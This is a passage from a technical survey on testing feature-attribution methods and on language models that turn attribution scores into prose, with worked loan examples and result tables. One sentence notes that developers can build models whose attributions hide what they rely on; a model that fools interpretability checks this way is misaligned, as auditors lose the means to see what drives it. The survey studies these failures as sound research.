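With 0.5 as the replacement, h1 stays at zero even when the missed payment and the high debt are both set to 0.5, so removing the debt has no effect. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0.5 for every input would give (0.25, 0, 0.25), the same ranking as gradient times input. A deletion test therefore favours methods that share its definition of a missing input. The insertion result depends on how we break the tie, because adding the short history before the missed payment lowers the area from 1.08 to 0.75.

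Real evaluations have the same problem. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heatmaps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They removed patches from 116 scans in four ways. Three replaced a patch with a fixed value, which was either far darker than anything in the scans ("black"), far brighter ("white"), or the lowest value in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the transformer from using the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the heatmap methods, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is attention rollout with gradients added.

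| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method did noticeably better than a random order, probably because values so far outside the normal range disrupt the network wherever they appear. The same heatmaps did far better than random with attention masking, so someone who had tried only black patches might have concluded that all the methods were useless. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout each ranked first in some settings, but their confidence intervals overlap throughout, so it is safer to call them tied.

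Poolpol and colleagues found another unfair comparison. Some methods explain one chosen class, whereas plain attention gives the same map for every class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than plain attention's 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from explaining one chosen class. The classifier was right on only 57 percent of the scans, so the rankings may differ for a more accurate one.

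Even two removal tests from the same toolkit can disagree about whether a method is better than random scores. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, used the Quantus toolkit to evaluate heatmaps of an image classifier. Integrated gradients did worse than random scores on selectivity (4.84 against 3.57, where lower is better) but better on pixel flipping (1.85 against 1.59, where higher is better). Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, cites earlier work in which methods that did well on deletion did poorly on insertion, and vice versa. These disagreements are a reason to run both tests with at least two kinds of replacement, and to always include a random order for comparison.

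### Removing inputs and retraining the network

When a network's accuracy falls after someone removes pixels, the cause may be the loss of information or just the strange appearance of the damaged image. ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), which *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, tries to separate the two. It works as follows:

1. Compute scores for every image in the data set.
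2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, say 30 percent of them, with a constant.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with other percentages and several random starting points.

The new network is trained on images with the constant patches, so the patches are no longer unfamiliar inputs. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the method had found pixels that carry information about the label.

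Some popular methods do poorly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when integrated gradients or guided backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, a network retrained on small photographs kept its original accuracy until 70 percent of the pixels were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly, and noted that satisfying axioms had not helped it find the important pixels. That comparison took 120 rounds of training (eight methods, five percentages and three runs of each), which was too many to repeat on a large data set.

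*GANMEX* (2020) points out a more basic weakness of ROAR, which is that it measures a series of new networks instead of the one that needs explaining. Suppose a lender stores each applicant's debt in two identical columns and its network uses only the first. A faithful method gives all the credit to the first column. But if we remove that column and retrain, the new network learns to use the copy and its accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the faithful method a low score. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed.

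ROAR also tends to favour smooth maps, partly because neighbouring pixels are largely redundant. If a map's high scores are scattered, ROAR removes isolated pixels, which the retrained network can infer from their neighbours. With a smooth map it removes whole regions, which are harder to reconstruct. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found that its own maps, once blurred, did about as well as Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and its successor, ROAD.

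*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduces ROAD ("remove and debias"), which avoids retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours, so that the gaps are hard to see, and then tests the original network. ROAD ranked eight attribution methods in almost the same order with and without retraining, with a rank correlation of 0.84 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-scoring ones were. ROAD is the better choice for evaluating explanations of a particular network, because it tests that network and needs far less computation. ROAR remains useful for finding out which pixels carry information about the label, regardless of which network uses them. Neither method compares sharp and blurry maps fairly.

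### Planting a cue

Another approach is to train a network whose behaviour the researcher already knows. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a misleading cue in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Each cue appeared only in images of one class, so the network could learn to use it as a shortcut. To confirm this, they added the cue to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as reliant on the cue if this switched its answer to the cue's class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and class.

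They then asked whether explanations could tell the two kinds of network apart:

- **The user suspects the cue.** Heatmaps of images that contained the tag or the stripes did highlight them. They were less reliable for the blurred background, which is hard to recognise even when a map highlights it.
- **The user does not suspect it.** Such a user may only look at ordinary images without the cue. For these images, the methods could not conclusively separate the reliant network from the normal one.
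- **The network does not use the cue.** Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the tag in images given to a normal network, which would raise a false alarm.

Concept-based explanations and rankings of training examples did not solve the problem of unsuspected cues either. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations was effective for people who did not know what to look for.

A perfectly faithful method can also miss an unsuspected cue. For a loan applicant with high debt and a short history, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives (0, 1, 0), and the zero for the short history is correct because the applicant has no missed payment. An auditor could check any number of applicants without missed payments and never learn that the network uses the short-history input. To confirm a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend taking inputs that contain it and explaining the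 output for the class it favours. But a user who already knows the cue can add it to some inputs and see whether the output changes, without an explanation method.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation, and argues that some explanations may help to detect cues that nobody suspects. Software that searches many explanations for unusual patterns might therefore find such cues, but a person looking through heatmaps may still miss them.

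Another test adds features at test time that the network never saw in training. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used features that matched the network's output, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every image from one class. LIME, SHAP and other methods often credited these features. Tan and colleagues treat this as an error because the network had not learned to use them. However, training on images with a dark corner doesn't force the weights for that corner to zero, so a bright pixel there could affect the output. The experiment would be more convincing with a separate check that removing the pixel left the output unchanged.

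The result also depends on how researchers measure overlap with a known region. They often keep only the heatmap pixels above some threshold and compare those with the region. Aksoy tested seven methods on 500 photographs of skin in which experts had outlined the lesions. At a threshold of 0.3, a smoothed version of integrated gradients scored higher than LIME on a measure of overlap (0.198 to 0.157), but at 0.7 it scored lower (0.054 to 0.157). Averaging over all thresholds avoids an arbitrary choice. However, an expert's outline shows where the disease is, which may not be the part of the image the network used, so only a planted cue that the network demonstrably uses can test faithfulness.

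A method that passes all of these tests can still fail, because developers can deliberately build models whose attributions hide what the models rely on.

### Agreement between methods

Explanation methods frequently disagree, though users often compare several in the hope that they will confirm each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation in that study's experiments, covering six methods and four tasks, was below 0.5.

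When explanation methods disagree, that is a useful warning, although they may only be measuring different things. Their agreement is limited evidence that they are right, because two methods can share a fault. Occlusion and gradient times input, for instance, both miss the loan applicant's high debt. Developers can also train a network to increase agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement part of the training objective and lets developers choose how much they want.

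Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution methods with each other and with direct interventions inside a language model. They took learned features from a sparse autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a small, old model, and trained a simple classifier to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answer. For the interventions, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

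With a small neural network as the classifier, the three methods agreed moderately to strongly with each other, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Their agreement with the interventions was much weaker:

| Classifier and scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| Linear classifier, its own weights | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |
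| Small neural network, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 (not significant) |
| Small neural network, integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 (not significant) |

SHAP gave some indication of which features had large effects, but none of whether they made GPT-2's output more positive or more negative. The linear classifier's own weights gave some indication of the direction of the effects but none of their size. These results covered 116 features, and none of the correlations remained significant when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with random samples of 20.

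They also edited reviews so that they knew the source of the change. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP did well at identifying the features whose activity had changed, scoring 0.79 where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, it scored only 0.52. Attributions computed on the edited sentence may provide little information about features that are no longer active.

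The study shows that agreement can't replace an intervention, but it doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed the classifier. SHAP explained the classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2, whose later layers may combine the features differently. The scores could therefore be faithful to the classifier and still fail this test. The study covers one layer of one model on one task, and its result is most relevant to people who use a classifier's attributions to decide which features matter to the language model.

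Feature rankings can also disagree between two training runs of the same network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when input features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means ordering every pair of features. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate networks may rely mainly on one or the other. A faithful ranking must place the feature that the network relies on more above the other, so retraining can reverse their order. A ranking can stay both faithful and stable only by leaving the two features tied, which makes it incomplete. A different ranking after retraining therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation method is faulty.

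### A limit on complete and linear methods

All the tests so far examine scores that a method has already produced. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) asks what anyone could infer from such scores. Suppose a user wants to know how a small change in one input would affect the output, for instance whether a higher income would raise or lower a risk score. The user can't see the model and has to choose between two possible behaviours using only the attributions.

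The theorem has three conditions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both axioms. The theorem needs linearity only for models that are a sum of separate functions of each input: each input must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- **The baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood.** The input varies continuously, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of small changes that the user is asking about.
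- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** It must contain models that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, any rule for guessing the behaviour from the attributions satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which it rules the behaviour out when it is absent. Each is taken for the possible model on which it is lowest. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

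Two models can have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. For a model with one input, at x = 1 with baseline 0, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). That is 1 for both f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − ReLU(4x − 2). Near x = 1, the first function rises with x, while the second falls, having peaked at 1.5 when x = 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the class has both.

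A worst-case result would matter little if such models were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random. They proved that under a suitable baseline the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for at least a quarter of these curves. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a given input, and which direction of change in that input would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to random on images, where each input was a single pixel.

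The theorem is narrower than some accounts suggest. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both of its requirements, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Their attributions still correctly divide the difference between the output and the baseline output. But they can't reliably show how the output would respond to a small change in an input unless the user knows more about the model. If the model is linear, for example, they identify its behaviour correctly. If the plain gradient exists at the input, it is reliable for small enough changes because it measures exactly that response.

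For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs and look at the results. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes when the user knows a limit L on how fast the output can change. To find out whether changing one input by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, the user tries n random changes and reports an effect if any of them moves the output that far. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

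1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a probability of 92 percent. If ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark, can change together, a probability above 90 percent takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

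## Turning attribution scores into prose with a language model

Attributions that pass these tests can still confuse a reader who doesn't know what a baseline is. A loan officer who sees 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 beside an applicant's name may take them for probabilities. Data scientists have often written the accompanying explanation, but many systems now use a language model (the narrator) to write it. Everything the narrator writes about the target model comes from the prompt or from its general knowledge.

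### From a table of scores to a paragraph

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes a pipeline that most systems share. With some details that individual systems add, it runs as follows:

1. The target model makes a prediction.
2. An attribution method, usually SHAP, scores each input.
3. Software ranks the inputs by the absolute size of their scores and keeps the top few.
4. The software puts the name, value, score and sign of each remaining input in a table.
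5. A prompt combines the table with context, such as what the model predicts and what each column means, and with instructions about length and style.
6. The language model writes the narrative.

For the loan applicant with all three marks, Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same scores with a baseline of zeros. Step 4 then produces this table:

| Rank | Input | This applicant | Baseline | Score | Direction |
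|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payment | yes | no | 0.75 | raises |
| 2 | High debt | yes | no | 0.5 | raises |
| 3 | Short credit history | yes | no | 0.25 | raises |

The rest of the prompt might read:

> A model gives loan applicants a risk score, where higher means riskier. This applicant scored 1.5. An applicant with none of the three marks scores 0. The table divides the difference among the inputs. Describe the table to a loan officer in two sentences. Use only the facts given here. Do not add causes, advice or claims about what would happen if an input changed.

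This narrative stays within those facts:

> The applicant has a risk score of 1.5, compared with 0 for someone with none of the three marks. The missed payment accounts for half of the difference (0.75), the high debt for a third (0.5) and the short credit history for the rest (0.25).

The prompt has to include the baseline score, or the narrator can't explain what the 0.75 is a share of. If step 3 drops some inputs, the prompt should also give the total of their scores. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model forecasts that a household will use 175.44 kilowatt-hours of electricity in a week, which is 23.44 above the base value. The five SHAP values in the prompt add up to only 5.35. The narrative attributes the forecast to recent use and the season, and doesn't mention that the listed scores leave more than three-quarters of the rise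 unexplained.

### Sentences the table does not support

Language models often add reasons that the attribution scores don't contain. The same electricity narrative correctly reports that the week of the year lowers the forecast by about 8 kilowatt-hours, then adds that "Autumn weather may reduce heating/cooling needs." The SHAP value only describes how the forecasting model used the week number, so it can't support this explanation, though the explanation may be true of French households. *How good is my story?* (2024) calls such additions assumptions and notes that nobody can check them against the SHAP table.

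A narrator with a less strict prompt could easily add any of these sentences about the loan applicant:

| Added sentence | Evidence it would need | True of the loan network? |
|---|---|---|
| The missed payment suggests that the applicant is struggling with money. | Facts about the applicant's life | The network contains nothing about this |
| Paying off the debt would lower the score by 0.5. | A run of the network without the debt | No, the score would stay at 1.5 |
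| The short history counted only because there was also a missed payment. | Scores for other applicants, or an interaction score | Yes |
| This is an unusually high score. | The scores of typical applicants | It is the highest possible score, but may be common |

The sentence about the short history is true, but the narrator could not have derived it from the table. A network that added 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for the three marks would produce the same table. In that network, the short history would count for everyone, and paying off the debt really would lower the score by 0.5.

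### Templates and language models

A fixed template avoids these additions because the software only fills in blanks, as in "The most important input is [name], with a contribution of [score]." The developer can check every possible sentence in advance, but the text is stiff and repetitive. Researchers first tried to fix this by fine-tuning small language models such as T5 and BART to summarise the scores, and now mostly prompt large ones.

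*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* calls list-like text a description and argues for narratives, in which the sentences connect and express cause and effect. In its example, a model rates a loan applicant as a good risk, although the size of the loan counts against her and her age counts in her favour by almost as much. The narrative has the model "starts by looking at" the loan, and then the applicant's age pulls the assessment back. This reads well but can mislead, because Shapley values average over every order in which the inputs could be added and so contain no such sequence.

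One option is to keep the language model but restrict what it can write. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) tested four prompting methods on 51,200 narratives about patients with memory problems. The patients had complete records, but Kamalov hid the results of expensive tests, such as brain scans, from the prediction model to study the effect of missing data. When nothing was hidden, 3 percent of the reports from prompts that asked for prose wrongly stated that a test was missing, compared with none from prompts that imposed a structured template.

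The prompt's contents also affected how narrators treated hidden results. The prediction model received a substitute for each hidden result, and 12 to 23 percent of the total attribution went to these substitutes. Narrators that received these scores sometimes cited the hidden results as evidence, and did so more often when the substitutes had higher scores. With an unrestricted prompt, open-weight narrators acknowledged that a result was missing in 48 percent of cases. Listing the missing results in the prompt raised this to 88 percent and made false citations about twenty times rarer, but it also led small models to report results as missing when none were.

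A template is safer for a letter refusing someone a loan, because there are few inputs and an invented reason could do serious harm. A language model is more useful when there are dozens of inputs and a different few matter in each case.

### XAIstories and Explingo

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, introduced XAIstories, which uses GPT-4 to write narrative explanations of a model's predictions. For tabular data, the prompt describes the data set, explains how SHAP works, and gives the predicted class and whether the prediction was correct. GPT-4 then has to write a "plausible, fluent story" of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made this prediction, based on the largest SHAP values and ending with a summary.

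The word "plausible" in that request is a problem, because plausibility makes an unfaithful explanation dangerous. Telling the language model whether the prediction was correct also encourages it to justify or criticise the model it is describing, and a lender deciding on a real application wouldn't have that information. In one narrative, a rejected loan applicant lives in his own house, but the table lists his housing as rented. Most data scientists in a survey found the narratives convincing, but five objected that they went further than the evidence, with one describing them as "postulating beyond the facts."

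XAIstories also explains a vision transformer that classifies images. A second network divides the photograph into labelled segments, and the software blurs each segment in turn to test whether the class changes. In one case the classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, but the prediction changed when the software blurred a cloud. GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The blurring shows only that the cloud affected the prediction. The resemblance to a trail is a guess, although someone could test it by replacing the cloud with one of a different shape. Without the blurring result, GPT-4 attributed the error to the long shape of the lighthouse, which sounds just as reasonable.

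*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses a more neutral prompt. GPT-4o receives an instruction to turn the explanation into a readable narrative, along with a list of triples such as (second floor square feet, 983, 16,217), where the last number is the SHAP value in dollars. A separate line describes the format, so the same prompt works for other attribution methods. The user can add a few handwritten narratives for the model to imitate.

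Zytek and colleagues generated 2,197 narratives about house prices, students' results, poisonous mushrooms and malicious PDF files. GPT-4o graded them for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and a formula based on the number of words graded their conciseness. Each grade has a maximum of 4:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
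| 1 handwritten | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| 5 handwritten | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| 1 handwritten, 3 generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

Fluency here means similarity to the handwritten style, so a prompt without examples was bound to score low. The handwritten examples made the narratives much shorter and closer to that style, but less accurate. The generated examples recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the software had kept only those that the same grader rated as fully accurate, so part of the gain may come from matching what the grader rates highly.

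Some of the accuracy problems came from comparisons such as "larger." One set of narratives about PDF files scored zero for accuracy even with the best prompts, probably because the handwritten examples used such comparisons (one called a 7-kilobyte file large) and the triples contained no typical file sizes. The solution is to put each input's average in the table, as *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* does.

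### Writing for different readers

A patient and a data scientist need different explanations of the same prediction. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built XstrAI, a system that separates the facts from the way it presents them. It first puts the prediction, the SHAP values and the rules for the narrative into a fixed record that is the same for every reader. One language model then plans the explanation for a patient, clinician or data scientist, a second writes it, and a third reviews it and can send it back for revision up to twice. The rules restrict claims about causes, diagnosis and treatment. In one case, the reviewing model rejected a narrative for a patient that listed high blood pressure among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although its SHAP value was negative.

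Three language models acting as judges ranked XstrAI against 11 simpler set-ups for predictions of diabetes and stroke. XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients. For data scientists, a single prompt that described the reader did better, probably because it produced the dense list of values those readers want.

The patient versions deserve more caution than these rankings suggest. They leave out the measured values and move inputs that a patient could change, such as body mass index, up an average of 0.62 places. Musicco and colleagues intended this, but a patient may conclude that weight mattered more to the model than it did, or that losing weight would lower the score, which a SHAP value can't establish. When another language model extracted the direction of each input's effect from the patient narratives, its agreement with the SHAP values was only 0.70, compared with 0.99 for the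 single prompts written for patients. Some of the gap may come from effects that the narratives mention without a clear direction, but a patient would also have trouble telling the direction of those effects.

### Narrating a picture of the scores

For tabular data, there is little reason to show a language model a chart. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) explains a neural network for energy systems and gives the language model the ranked SHAP and LIME results as structured text instead of plots. Images are harder to describe this way because a 224 × 224 pixel heatmap contains 50,176 scores and no named inputs.

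In *LangXAI*, Nguyen, Clement and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Vision, a language model that accepts images, an attribution heatmap along with the original picture, the prediction and the correct answer. Their system explains neural networks that classify images, outline regions or detect objects. They compared its explanations with those of one expert on five samples per task. The explanations scored 0.86 to 0.93 out of 1 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, but only 0.26 to 0.30 on BLEU, a stricter measure of matching word sequences. Two texts about the same photograph will resemble each other anyway, and neither measure tests whether the target model used what the text describes.

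A picture of attribution scores loses information that a table would keep. The language model has to estimate the scores from colours, and it can't check whether they add up to the network's output. *ThermEval* (2026) tested a related skill, reading the temperature scale beside a thermal image. Most modern models were almost perfect, but one often read values such as 33.5 as 335, and another sometimes added 200 to every value.

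The colours also cover the object that the narrator is supposed to describe. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, instead blacked out the regions with low scores. If v is a pixel's score between 0 and 1, they multiplied the pixel by

M = 1 / (1 + exp(α(β − v)))

where β is the score at which a pixel becomes half visible and α sets how sharp the change is. They read the resulting descriptions of 200 images and judged whether each was acceptable. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share of acceptable descriptions rose from 54 percent with a coloured overlay to 79 percent with the blacked-out image. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 76 to 86 percent.

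However, the mask discards most of the differences between scores. With the paper's settings of α = 25 and β = 0.4, a pixel with a score of 0.3 keeps 8 percent of its brightness, while pixels with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 both keep over 99 percent. The narrator can therefore describe which region mattered, but not how much one visible part mattered compared with another.

Even exact attribution scores would not show which property of a region the image model used. As *TextCAM* (2025) points out, a heatmap may highlight a bird's beak without revealing whether the model relied on its shape, colour or texture. A language model that can see the photograph is likely to name one of these anyway.

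### A factorial study of what affects the scores

Lukassen and colleagues varied four parts of the pipeline at once to find out which ones matter. The task was to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. The study combined:

- four forecasting models: XGBoost and a random forest (both collections of decision trees), a small neural network, and SARIMAX, a classical statistical model
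- SHAP values, LIME values or no attributions
- three narrators: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3-8B
- eight prompting styles: a plain instruction, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning with and without examples, a six-part outline, an expert role, repeated self-criticism, and merging seven drafts

SARIMAX had no SHAP or LIME versions, so there were ten combinations of model and attributions. DeepSeek-R1 already reasons step by step, so it used only six of the eight prompting styles, while the other two narrators used all eight. With three test weeks, this gives 10 × 3 × (6 + 8 + 8) = 660 narratives. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 graded each narrative from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts, and helpfulness in judging how much to trust the forecast.

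| What varied | Average score | Largest share of variation explained on any criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator | DeepSeek-R1 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29, Llama-3-8B 3.90 | 50% (relevance to experts) |
| Prompting style | From 4.44 (seven drafts) to 4.01 (outline, and step-by-step with examples) | 14% (accuracy) |
| Forecasting model, without SARIMAX | XGBoost 4.38, random forest 4.23, neural network 4.19 | 12% (relevance to lay users) |
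| Attributions, without SARIMAX | SHAP 4.28, LIME 4.28, none 4.24 | 2% (relevance to experts) |

The choice of narrator mattered most. DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o may be inflated, because DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges and language models tend to rate their own writing more highly. That bias can't explain why Llama-3-8B scored so much lower than GPT-4o, though the other judge, GPT-4, may have rated GPT-4o, its successor, too highly.

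A plain instruction scored 4.35, almost as high as merging seven drafts, which used about seven times as many tokens. Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning lowers scores, but the averages are not comparable because DeepSeek-R1, the best narrator, never used that style. If DeepSeek-R1 scored its usual 4.66 with the plain instruction, the other two narrators averaged about 4.2 with it, nearly the same as their 4.17 with step-by-step reasoning.

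SARIMAX received the lowest average score without attributions, 4.10, although statisticians regard it as readable and it forecast more accurately than the random forest and the neural network. Its prompt contained a full statistical summary, which is harder to put into plain language than a list of recent weeks. The low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of describing that summary more than a problem with readable models in general.

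On average across the models, attributions raised only the scores for relevance to experts, from 3.78 to 3.97 with SHAP and 3.94 with LIME. These scores rose for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 but not for Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-R1's scores for relevance to lay users also rose, from 4.61 to about 4.8.

The prompt without attributions still contained the forecast, the value of every input and the model's typical error, so this result does not show that attributions hardly matter. Knowing that a household used a lot of electricity last week is enough to write a sensible explanation of why a model expects high use next week. The typical error is also most of what a reader needs to judge how far to trust the forecast, so there was little reason to expect the helpfulness scores to change.

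The accuracy criterion also made the comparison easier. The judges checked each narrative only against the information in its prompt, and were told not to penalise it for omitting information that the prompt didn't supply. Consider the loan applicant with high debt and a short history, whose score is 1. A narrator without attributions would probably write that both marks raised the score, and nothing in its prompt would contradict this. The attributions for the missed payment, debt and short history are (0, 1, 0), so a judge who had them would mark that sentence as wrong. The scores therefore measure whether a narrative is clear, plausible and consistent with its prompt, but not whether it is faithful to the forecasting model. A fairer test would give the judges the SHAP values for every narrative, including those written without them.

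The evidence is also narrow, because all 660 narratives describe the same 12 forecasts for one household. Electricity use is easy to guess about from common sense. Attributions might make a larger difference in a field like genetics, where a narrator can't rely on such guesses.

### From tree models to neural networks

Many of these results come from collections of decision trees. XAIstories and XstrAI both used random forests for their tables, and the neural network in the factorial study was deliberately weak. The narrator receives only a table, so the lessons about prompts and invented causes should apply to any target model with named inputs. The factorial study supports this, because the effect of adding attributions did not differ noticeably between the tree models and the neural network.

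SHAP values are less reliable for neural networks than for trees, where software can compute them exactly. For neural networks, it usually has to estimate them from samples, so two inputs that score 0.26 and 0.25 in one run may switch order in the next. The language model will still describe the first input as more important, without a caveat. The software should therefore estimate the error over several runs and mark such inputs as tied before it builds the table.

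For images and text, someone first has to group thousands of pixels or tokens into named parts. XAIstories used a network that recognises 133 kinds of object and background. If a classifier depends on something outside that list, such as a watermark, the language model has no label for it and will probably attribute the prediction to a nearby object.

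## Checking the prose against the scores

A narrative about a prediction can be wrong because the language model misreports the attribution table or because the table describes the target model inaccurately. Software can check for the first error by comparing the text with the table. This comparison doesn't require running the target model, so it can't detect the second error. Detecting that error requires tests of the scores themselves, such as deletion and planted cues.

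### Rank, sign and value

A table contains numbers and a narrative contains sentences, so the check in *How good is my story?* uses a second language model to turn the narrative back into a table:

1. The second model, called the extractor, receives the narrative and a list of all the input features, but not their attributions.
2. For each feature that the narrative mentions, it returns a rank (how important the text makes the feature), a sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the output) and a value, if the text gives an exact one. It also returns any reason that the text offers for the effect.
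3. A simple rule compares the ranks, signs and values with the originals. Each accuracy is the number of correct entries divided by the number that the text states.

Suppose the narrator receives the loan applicant's scores of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and writes that the missed payment raised the risk score most, followed by the short credit history and then the high debt.

| Input | Rank in table | Rank in narrative | Sign in table | Sign in narrative |
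|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 1 | + | + |
| High debt | 2 | 3 | + | + |
| Short history | 3 | 2 | + | + |

The narrative gets 1 of 3 ranks and all 3 signs right. Swapping two ranks always makes both wrong, and the penalty is the same whether the two scores were 0.5 and 0.25 or 0.26 and 0.25. Low rank accuracy is therefore less alarming than low sign accuracy.

*How good is my story?* tested the extractor, GPT-4o, on 60 narratives generated from tables with shuffled scores, and the check flagged all of them. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that the researchers had written themselves, but 7 of those contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, leaving one false alarm among 53 correct narratives. Shuffling usually causes several errors, and catching any one of them is enough to flag a narrative, so this test doesn't show how often the extractor would miss a single reversed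 sign. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, the researchers compared 100 narratives with their extractions by hand and found 94 extractions completely correct.

The approach also works for token attributions. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) used fixed rules to check a language model's descriptions of gradient, integrated-gradients and occlusion scores, and confirmed 181 of 204 claims, or 89 percent.

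### Mistakes that sound right

Language models rarely make mistakes when copying a ranking. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the ranked inputs behind 500 predictions of loan default from each of two credit models, and asked for the same ranking back as a structured list. Of 3,000 lists, 2,999 had the right inputs in the right order. The other changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". The language models did much worse when asked for rankings without being given any attributions. Because the study collected lists rather than sentences, it couldn't test whether a language model reports directions correctly or adds causes.

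Errors are much more common in prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* generated explanations for 400 people whom a model had classed as likely to default, quit a job, fail a school year or fail the bar exam. Each prompt named the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Narrator | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
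| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
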